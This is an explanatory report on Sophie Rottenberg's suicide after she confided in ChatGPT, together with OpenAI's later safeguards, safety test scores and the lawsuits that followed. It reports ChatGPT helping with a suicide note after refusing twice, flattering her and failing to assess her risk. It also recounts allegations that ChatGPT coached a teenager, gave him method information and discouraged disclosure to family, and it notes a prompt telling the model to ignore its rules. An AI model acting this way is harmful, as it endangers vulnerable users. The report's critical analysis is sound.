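Whiteside also saw shame in the log, and ChatGPT neither recognised nor questioned it. Reiley has come to a similar view, that her daughter, who had been successful and seemed very competent, took falling apart as evidence that she had failed. Shame may help explain the secrecy, because someone who is ashamed has most to lose by confiding in people whose good opinion she values, and nothing to lose by confiding in a chatbot.

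Whiteside says ChatGPT could have explored why Rottenberg kept her suicidal thoughts secret, and told her that many people in the same situation have found someone they could trust, even when that had seemed impossible. It could then have helped her work out how to raise the subject with her therapist or her parents, Whiteside says. Whiteside struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult.

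She is only one reader, though, and she knew that Rottenberg had died. An unrelated study offers a check on her reading. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) reports how 17 licensed therapists replied in writing to two fictional clients, one of whom described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. The researchers had put the same scripted messages to seven chatbots on 1 May 2024, a few months before Rottenberg set up Harry. One was ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, a predecessor of the model she probably used.

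| Average per respondent | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists then read replies from ChatGPT and two companion chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They ranked ChatGPT best with the suicidal client, but found that the chatbots did too little to establish whether the client had a plan, the means or the intent to act. One therapist said of a ChatGPT reply that a person under high stress would not read all that text.

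The averages cover all seven chatbots, so ChatGPT's own figures may differ. The client's messages followed a script regardless of the replies, so the study can't show what a good question would have led a client to say. Still, these therapists had never seen Rottenberg's log, and they noticed the same problems that Reiley and Whiteside found in it, too few questions and too much advice.

### Whether ChatGPT was built to hold her attention

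Wright was speaking about chatbots in general when giving a commercial reason for their flattery, that it keeps people engaged. Whiteside is the only clinician NPR names as having read the log.

OpenAI denies that aim. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published two weeks before Reiley's essay, the company says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

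Later reporting suggests that this figure mattered a lot to OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that by April 2025 their rate of return had become an important measure. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises another part of the investigation. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns that a model from that spring was too eager to validate users, but managers overruled the team after tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that in October 2025 the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

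OpenAI's denial can therefore be literally true while much of Wright's argument still holds. Someone who tells a chatbot about her despair for ten minutes every morning adds little to time spent, but she counts as an ideal user if the measure is how often people return.

However, most of this evidence concerns the months after Rottenberg died, and none of it shows that anyone tuned the replies she received to keep her using ChatGPT. The theory could account for the praise in her log and the offers of more support at the end of ChatGPT's replies. It is harder to reconcile with ChatGPT urging her to contact someone else immediately. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT asked so few questions, since more questions would have kept her talking for longer.

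### What a crisis counsellor would have asked

Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline, like ChatGPT, answer strangers by text, so their rules are a useful comparison. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its companion guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, requires them to ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have taken any action to harm themselves today. In a text conversation, counsellors should ask within roughly five to seven messages.

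If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor must assess desire, intent, capability and "buffers", meaning whatever holds the person back. The two then work out a safety plan.

Callers seem to value this approach. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports that nearly 98% of suicidal callers thought the call had helped and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers were more likely to find the call effective if they felt that the counsellor had connected with them, worked with them to solve problems and attended to their safety. The callers had chosen to call and were judging the calls themselves, so the findings don't prove that the questions save lives.

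### The message about intermittent thoughts

When Rottenberg wrote that she intermittently had suicidal thoughts and asked what she should do, ChatGPT praised her and gave her the six steps. Most of this information was sound. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) gave an almost identical question as an example of medium risk. The researcher did not want chatbots to penalise people for sharing an emotional state, but suggested that repeatedly returning to suicide from different angles could trigger another kind of flag.

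A counsellor would have held back most of the list and asked about that day's thoughts first, as Whiteside said she would. "Intermittently" might mean twice a year or every evening. The counsellor would then have asked about a plan, earlier attempts and who else knew.

The safety plan comes after those answers because its contents depend on them. ChatGPT told Rottenberg to identify her triggers and list her coping strategies, which left her to do alone what a counsellor would have done with her.

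ChatGPT could have closed most of these gaps without new technology. When Rottenberg wrote on another occasion that she felt terrible, it asked what was weighing on her. Here it could have asked one question about the suicidal thoughts, given the 988 number in a single line and left everything else for later. Asking who else knew would have been especially useful, since she told ChatGPT at another point that nobody did.

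Reiley suggests in her essay that a chatbot might require the user to complete a safety plan before it gives any further advice. This would at least pause the conversation. But Rottenberg could have filled in the form as neatly as she wrote the list of daily habits that reassured her parents.

No wording could have supplied the follow-up. The 988 guide has counsellors offer further contact as needed, whereas Harry replied only when she wrote.

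### The message about Thanksgiving

ChatGPT responded to the increased danger when Rottenberg stated her plan in an early November message. Instead of giving tips as it had before, it urged her to reach out to "someone" right away.

Her one sentence gave a counsellor plenty to follow up:

| | What she had written | A natural next question |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | She was planning suicide but did not want to die by it | How strong is the wish today? |
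| Intent | A rough date | Why then, and how settled is it? |
| Capability | Nothing | Have you thought about how, and could you do it now? |
| Buffers | Her family | What would it be like to tell them? |

Her family was the only reason she gave for not acting, and it deserved the most attention. ChatGPT answered with general statements about her worth and did not mention them. Not wanting to hurt her parents gave her a reason to live, but it probably also gave her a reason to hide how ill she was. When she did tell them in December, she began by reassuring them.

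Reiley believes that a human therapist would have had to escalate at this point, perhaps to inpatient treatment. The 988 rules suggest a milder response. They define imminent risk as a very short time between the person's present state and actions that could lead to their suicide, and a date three or four weeks away might not meet that definition. Even when the risk is imminent, counsellors have to look for the least invasive way to keep the person safe, and they send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. If Sophie's answer about capability had been reassuring, a counsellor would probably have kept talking, made a safety plan with her and arranged to speak again soon, though a therapist who knew her might have done more.

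ChatGPT could have asked all four questions in the table. It could also have kept asking who "someone" was until she gave a name, then helped her write to that person, the sort of task she regularly used it for. It could not have made sure she sent the message. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with intent needs a connection to a human trained in risk assessment, and ChatGPT could only recommend one.

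### How much of the criticism is hindsight

Anyone who reads these exchanges now knows that Rottenberg died by suicide, so every question ChatGPT failed to ask looks like a fatal mistake. Most of the million or more people who send ChatGPT similar messages in a given week do not die by suicide. A fairer test of a criticism is whether it would have made sense to someone reading the message on the day it arrived.

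Several of ChatGPT's replies would have looked wrong even to a reader who didn't know that Sophie had died. When she stated a plan, ChatGPT should have asked about it, and when she said she was deceiving her therapist, it should have asked why. Helping with the note was wrong by ChatGPT's own standard, since it had just refused to do so. The therapists in Scholich's study, who complained about poor risk assessment, were judging replies to a fictional client, so they had no outcome to influence them.

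Other criticisms depend more on the outcome. It is unclear whether Sophie ignored the lists, whether the praise did any harm, or whether a hospital stay would have saved her. Reiley says the family can't know the last of these.

Comparisons with a "real therapist" also need some care. The therapist Reiley describes in her criticisms hears the truth and acts on it, but Sophie misled her actual therapist, who never heard it. Sophie's parents, one of them a depression researcher, knew about the December crisis and still came to believe that it had passed. Reiley describes Sophie as very persuasive.

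This kind of concealment is common. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in helping suicidal people, responded to the essay with *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), published on her website Speaking of Suicide. She cites research in which two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week before, and another study in which 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or physician. Freedenthal hid her own suicidal thoughts at 25, long before chatbots, and thinks it unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy.

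Her evidence helps explain why the therapist and the family missed the danger. It is a weaker excuse for ChatGPT's replies, because Sophie had volunteered her suicidal thoughts, the rough date and the fact that she was deceiving her therapist. More questions might have made her stop writing, or give the chatbot the same reassuring answers she gave her parents. Counsellors take that risk in every conversation, and they are still required to ask.

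### What OpenAI has said about the case

OpenAI's comments have been short and general. For Reiley's essay, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company was developing automated tools to better detect and respond to distress, and that it cared deeply about users' safety and well-being. On 26 August 2025, eight days after the essay appeared and in the same week that Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it, without naming anyone. Rottenberg was 29, but the statement OpenAI gave Scripps News that October began with the protection of minors, perhaps because the report also covered the Raine case.

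In a 2026 statement to NPR, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila called the situation heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care and that OpenAI had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with input from mental health experts. Raila also said that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time, the subject of OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

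None of these statements discusses the replies Rottenberg received or explains why ChatGPT helped with the note after refusing twice. Better recognition of indirect cues would have made little difference to the two exchanges above, because she wrote outright that she had suicidal thoughts and later that she had a plan. ChatGPT recognised both statements but failed to ask her about them.

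## August 2025 to May 2026: how OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers to suicidal users

In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underrate the severity of content, which had let through some replies it meant to block.

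### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI did not give a cause, but the way a model produces text suggests a few. Each reply depends partly on the model's earlier replies. A message about suicide stands out near the start of a conversation, but after several hundred friendly messages in which Harry did whatever Rottenberg asked, the most likely next reply is one in which Harry does so again.

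A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. At 300 words a page, Rottenberg's log would come to about 540,000 words, several times GPT-4o's limit. If she kept one conversation going for months, the model would have lost access to its oldest messages, and any new conversation would have started without the text of earlier ones. ChatGPT could save selected facts about a user, but nothing published shows whether it saved any about her suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

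The help with the suicide note fits OpenAI's description best, because ChatGPT refused twice and then complied. The answer to the Thanksgiving plan fits less well, because it still steered her toward other people, as OpenAI intended. Weakened training cannot explain the missing questions, because the reply OpenAI approved in its 2024 guidance also lacked them.

### Why a classifier misses things

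A classifier gives each passage a score, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. That choice is difficult because few messages concern suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. A classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would flag 495 real cases and 9,995 harmless messages, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for rare diseases. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more people who write about despair in mild or indirect terms.

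OpenAI said in August that it was adjusting these thresholds, but this would have made little difference to most of what Harry wrote. A sympathetic list of coping strategies doesn't go against the model's safety training, so the classifiers had nothing to block. The note is probably the exception, though the classifiers might also give a gentle letter to one's parents a low score.

A better classifier wouldn't have brought in another person either. OpenAI's human reviewers handled threats to others, and the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It was already considering what became Trusted Contact, an optional alert to a person the user has chosen.

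### Reasoning models and the October update

GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model earlier in August. OpenAI said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Rottenberg probably used. On 2 September the company announced that it was starting to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The company said GPT-5's reasoning version applies safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, which mentioned Reiley's essay among the events leading up to the announcement.

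A program called a router makes the switch during the conversation. OpenAI (2025) said the router redirects the sensitive parts, so a user who has picked a fast model may get some replies from a different one. The router can only help if it detects the distress. Rottenberg's two plainest messages, about intermittent suicidal thoughts and about a plan, would have been easy to detect.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes test results that help to roughly check whether the switch made sense. Instant is the fast default model, and Thinking is the reasoning model. Each score is the share of a model's replies that contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI chose the test conversations because earlier models had handled them badly.

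| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 46.6% |

In September, the reasoning model was clearly the safer choice for suicidal users. It still failed more than half of these hard cases when they involved delusions, and the updated Instant model soon did far better. That may be why OpenAI changed which model the router used in October for people who had selected a non-reasoning model or let ChatGPT choose.

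The October column refers to an update that OpenAI released on 3 October, after working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, and others rated or analysed its answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, reported that the update had raised the score for self-harm intent from 87.4% to 93.3%. In the November table above, the same two versions have the same score for self-harm intent. The gain on requests for instructions was 8.5 points in both the addendum and the table.

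OpenAI cautions that these tests may evolve, so the disappearance doesn't prove that the update failed. But Rottenberg stated an intention, which is closer to the "intent" test than to the one about instructions, and the improvement on the "intent" test was not stable.

### How many people, and what counts as a good reply

On 27 October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Rottenberg's November message would have put her in that group. Her earlier message about intermittent thoughts would not have, because it mentioned no plan or intention. It would have counted toward OpenAI's separate figure for messages, 0.05%, which also includes suicidal ideation and implicit signs.

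NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes the resulting million-plus people as users who discuss suicide and self-harm. That group is more loosely defined than the one OpenAI counted, and presumably larger. The figure covers one week, so the yearly number must be higher unless the same users return every week. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially. Its detection system allows some false positives to catch more real cases, and it can still miss people who never say anything explicit.

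The company also reported that replies falling short of its "desired behavior" on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common in live use. OpenAI's staff defined that behavior in detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which described ideal and undesired replies, and outside mental health experts reviewed the guides. A reply counts as compliant only if it fully meets the guide, which is a stricter test than the absence of forbidden content. The post does not describe the criteria for suicidal users in enough detail to show whether a reply must ask about a suicide plan.

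The 65% is an estimate of the combined effect of the new model and the other safeguards introduced around that time. It is a relative reduction from an unstated starting rate, so it could mean that the share of replies falling short dropped from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI separately tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated 91% of its replies compliant, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5, a reduction in failures of about 61%.

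OpenAI picks the test conversations for their difficulty, so neither number is the chance that a suicidal person will get a bad answer. OpenAI calls these conversations closer to a "worst case", and explained in the November addendum that they are typically very long and seeded with undesired replies from older models. Live measurements cover what people write to ChatGPT, but bad replies in sensitive situations are so rare that a small trial gives a very uncertain result. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with its predecessor in live use, the early result for suicide and self-harm was neutral, with low statistical confidence.

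The test scores may also overstate the improvement. If a company builds a test from conversations that its existing models got wrong, almost any new model will score better, because some of its mistakes will be in other conversations. New conversations that weren't selected for failure would give a fairer comparison.

### What the clinicians found

Psychiatrists and psychologists also judged the replies, and their findings are the most useful for Rottenberg's case because they compared the October model with GPT-4o. In a sample of 630, they found that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the rate for either model.

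Improvements were smaller in clinicians' ratings than in the automated grading, and the difference was greater in other areas. For unhealthy emotional reliance, failures fell from 50% to 3% in the automated grading, a reduction of 94%, while clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers. The comparison is imperfect because the automated grading used the August version of GPT-5 as its baseline and the clinicians used GPT-4o. Even so, it would be unwise to substitute the automated scores for a clinician's opinion.

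Across the three areas OpenAI studied, the clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Even two clinicians who each rejected a quarter of the replies at random would agree about 63% of the time. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair. With that much disagreement, the difference between a model that scores 91% and one that scores 94% depends heavily on whose standard the grader applies.

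### Safety summaries

The August 2025 post did not settle how to handle warning signs spread over several conversations. On 14 May 2026, OpenAI described its approach, the safety summary. A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes a short factual note about earlier messages that might matter in a rare, high-risk situation. If a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the note in its response, for example by refusing a detail it would otherwise supply.

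OpenAI distinguishes these notes from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises answers. It keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should use it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT had become better at recognizing risk within one long conversation. It reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases "improved by 50%" in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gave no starting rates and did not say whether these were relative gains or percentage points. If ChatGPT had previously responded safely in 40% of the long test conversations, the new rate would be 60% if the gain was relative and 90% if it was in percentage points.

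The new version can't have scored above 100%, so the old one scored at most 67% if the gain was a relative 50%, or at most 50% if the gain was 50 percentage points. On either reading, ChatGPT failed at least a third of these long conversations before the update. By the same arithmetic, it failed at least 28% of the cases spread over several conversations.

OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations in October 2025, but that result concerned conversations in which someone asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The May test involved conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request that may look ordinary by itself. Rottenberg's conversations were much more like those in the May test, on which OpenAI had only recently improved ChatGPT's performance.

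The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect every later answer that relies on it. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without them.

### Self-harm scores in later models

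OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Recent cards include two self-harm tests. One scores only the last reply in a difficult conversation based on real use. The other scores every reply in a long conversation with a simulated user, who adapts to the model's answers and tries to draw out a bad one. OpenAI runs both tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards.

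These results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

| Model | Last reply in a hard conversation | All replies in simulated long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.7% | 97.7% |
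| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.5 Instant, the default in ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the safety summaries, scored lower on both tests than the older GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI judged it largely comparable to its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies in trials with live users. The company said it would investigate why the test results differed from those of the live trials.

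GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, gave forbidden content in about 14% of its replies to the simulated users, compared with about 2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also had Sol write a new final reply for real conversations with GPT-5.5 and found no significant change in self-harm violations, so Sol's poor result with hostile simulated users may not carry over to everyday use.

Scores for a model with the same name can change between cards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a self-harm score of 95.9% at its launch in April 2026, but the July card lists 91.7%. The later cards use the most recent version of each older model, and the tests vary somewhat.

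Results began to improve in September 2026, at least for the most capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in self-harm tests with simulated users. It also made significant gains on harder conversations in which no single message reveals the person's intention. OpenAI ran these conversations with and without safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, performed about as well with simulated users as the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. How safely ChatGPT answers a suicidal person may therefore depend on which model they are using.

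All these scores count only breaches of policy, a point the blogger thezvi made in *GPT 5.5* about the April 2026 card, in which he found no improvement on mental health or self-harm. A model could score 100% without ever asking a suicidal person a question. Harry's six-step reply would very probably pass, since it contained no harmful instructions.

### Rottenberg's messages under the newer safeguards

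The changes best address Rottenberg's requests for help with her suicide note. Training on long conversations is meant to stop ChatGPT from refusing a request and later granting it. If Rottenberg had made her third request in a new conversation and presented it as ordinary editing, a safety summary could also have given the model what she had said before. OpenAI has not published a test of requests for suicide notes, so it is unknown how often a current model would keep refusing.

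A summary might also help with questions like hers about medicines and doses. The accounts present them as ordinary questions about treatment, which would not be alarming on their own, but they called for more care because she had described a plan for suicide. Whether a summary would help depends on how long OpenAI keeps it. Rottenberg stated her plan about three months before she died, and "a limited time" could be longer or shorter than that.

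Rottenberg's message that she had not told anyone about her suicidal ideation, and did not plan to, comes closest to what OpenAI calls emotional reliance. The October 2025 post includes a sample conversation with a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. In the approved reply, the chatbot says it should add to what other people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Ursula Whiteside wanted ChatGPT to explore much the same thing with Rottenberg. Unlike Rottenberg, the sample user isn't suicidal and isn't hiding anything from a therapist.

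The benefit is less certain for the messages about intermittent thoughts and about Thanksgiving. ChatGPT had already recognised both, so routing them to a more careful model would help only if that model had learned to ask about them. OpenAI's post contains no sample reply to a suicidal user. Its sample reply to a frightened person with delusions ends by asking which part feels most frightening, but it first gives a five-step grounding exercise, several bulleted lists and a mention of 988, so it is at least as long as the replies that Reiley compared to emails.

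The summaries also don't let ChatGPT follow up with a user. A summary might record that a user had named a date, but OpenAI describes using the summaries to make replies safer, and ChatGPT would still be able to respond only when Rottenberg wrote to it.

Probably none of these changes would have affected the list of daily habits that reassured her parents in January. A request for small, healthy things to do each day gives a model no reason to refuse, even if it has information that the person has been suicidal. A good reply might first ask how she had been since the autumn, but it would very likely still include the list.

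## Lawsuits and laws since August 2025, and whether they would reach this case

Laura Reiley told The Times in September 2025 that she did not intend to take legal action against OpenAI, although she thinks a chatbot is a faulty consumer product if it could harm its many vulnerable users. Other bereaved families have made much the same argument in court. Their lawyers treat ChatGPT as a product, like a car or a heater, and ask whether OpenAI made it safe enough to release.

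Sophie's parents have not sued, so they cannot use discovery, the usual way to get answers from a company, in which plaintiffs can demand internal records and question staff under oath. The family has the log, but does not know whether OpenAI's classifiers flagged any of Sophie's messages, or why ChatGPT helped with the note after refusing twice. New York, where they live, and California, where OpenAI is based, both generally allow two years from a death to sue over it, so the parents would have until early February 2027 to reconsider.

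### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the suits combine several claims, and Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* explains the main ones. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous and caused injury when someone used it as intended. Liability is strict, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company was careless. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company knew of a risk and did not disclose it. A negligence claim does require carelessness, such as releasing a chatbot without adequate safety testing when harm was foreseeable. In a wrongful-death claim, relatives seek compensation for a death that one of these faults led to.

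California courts will find a product's design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. Rottenberg's log would suit the second test. ChatGPT already asked her questions about lesser troubles, so it could have asked about her plan. It also refused twice to write a suicide note, which suggests that a version that refused a third time was feasible.

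OpenAI could reply that Rottenberg changed the product by pasting in a prompt that told the model to ignore its rules. But manufacturers usually have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a therapist prompt popular on Reddit is easy to foresee. The prompt also doesn't seem to have stopped ChatGPT from recommending professional help.

A court first has to accept that a chatbot is a product and that the First Amendment right to free speech doesn't protect its replies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose companion chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In an early ruling on these questions, the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's First Amendment argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But the case was still at an early stage, and other judges don't have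 to follow the ruling.

California has also barred AI developers from defending civil suits by arguing that their AI acted on its own. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists the bill that made this change among those that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had first used ChatGPT for homework.

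The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son Adam's "suicide coach". In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they say that it presented itself as uniquely understanding, worked to displace his ties with his family, and told him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". They also allege that it gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, discouraged him from telling his family about his thoughts, and kept prompting him with follow-up questions even as the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so this is one side's account.

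*OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that the teen's family has asked for damages and an order that would make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse to answer questions about self-harm methods and warn people about psychological dependency.

OpenAI denied liability in a November 2025 court filing. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safeguards. It attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product.

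Like Adam, Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months without her family knowing, and both probably used versions of GPT-4o. But Adam was a minor, and the published exchanges with Rottenberg contain nothing like the most serious allegations in his case. None shows ChatGPT giving her a method or telling her to keep her thoughts from her family. It urged her to contact someone and advised her to limit her access to means of suicide.

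The Raines' side criticizes ChatGPT for asking follow-up questions, while Reiley and Whiteside criticize it for asking Rottenberg too few. Both could be right, because asking whether someone has a plan is different from asking something that merely prolongs the chat. A company facing both complaints would still tell a jury that it would be blamed whether or not ChatGPT asked questions.

### Suing over what a chatbot failed to do

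A suit over Rottenberg's death would mostly concern omissions, and courts are less willing to impose liability for a failure to help than for a harmful act. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* was a claim against pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide. The California Supreme Court held in 1988 that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. OpenAI could argue that the duty is no greater for a chatbot than for a pastor. A design-defect claim partly avoids this problem because it depends on how the company built the product rather than on a counsellor's duty to a client.

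Some plaintiffs do object to what ChatGPT failed to do. In the petition that brought several of the suits together, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), their lawyers allege that ChatGPT reinforces distorted thinking by failing to challenge it, a criticism Reiley shares. The lawyers also allege that it misses chances to intervene when a user shows ambivalence. Rottenberg showed such ambivalence in her November message, when she wrote that she was planning suicide and really didn't want to do it.

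Rottenberg's age would not have prevented a suit. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself and romanticised suicide during a four-hour conversation. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, counts nine causes of action in their complaint, including a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide through its design. A June 2026 suit looks closer to Rottenberg's situation. It was brought by a mother whose daughter had confided in GPT-4o before her death (Tech Justice Law, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). The mother alleges that the model itself titled some of her daughter's chats "Trying Again Together".

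### Proving that ChatGPT caused a death

The plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's fault was a substantial factor in the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal link to any earlier wrong. They have made exceptions, for example where the wrong produced an impulse the person could not control.

Rottenberg's parents would have found this very difficult. By her own account, she was already having suicidal thoughts when she first mentioned them to Harry in the published messages. She also had unexplained physical symptoms and trouble with work. She had a human therapist, and her parents had known since mid-December that she had been in danger. OpenAI's lawyers could quote her mother, who has written that Harry didn't kill Sophie.

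The family's best argument would be that ChatGPT deprived Sophie of a chance to survive. Better questions might have led her to tell someone in November, three months before she died. But a civil court normally asks whether the person would probably have survived otherwise. If better replies would have cut her risk of dying by 30%, that would be an excellent reason to change the product, but a claim based on it could still fail.

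Helping with the note is ChatGPT's clearest failure in the log, but it does little to prove causation. A lawyer could argue that a softer note made it easier for her to leave her parents, or that a third refusal, with a question about her safety, might have interrupted her. Both are possible, but none of the published messages supports either.

Foreseeability might have been easier to prove. OpenAI is defending a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known what Rottenberg planned, because she stated her plan and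 a rough date. It might answer that she told a program and that no employee read the message.

Whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI's conduct is also still in dispute. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida attack argues it does not.

A federal ruling from April 2026 suggests how closely courts will look at causation in each death. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit in state court concerns her death, and his estate's suit in federal court concerns his. Judge Seeborg declined to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull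 plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) adds that a federal court may defer to a state court in this way only in "exceptional" circumstances. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

### The coordinated California cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court combined 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, number 5431, so that one judge can manage the evidence and legal arguments the cases share. OpenAI supported the plan. Two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it.

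The order also paused all 12 cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of the whole group. The Raines had filed more than two months before the seven plaintiffs who asked for coordination, so they had the most to lose from waiting. But the shared proceeding could also help them. The petitioners' lawyers wrote that their cases involve the same version of ChatGPT, and they expected to review terabytes of stored data. If some of this data becomes public, people could learn how OpenAI tested the model that probably answered Rottenberg.

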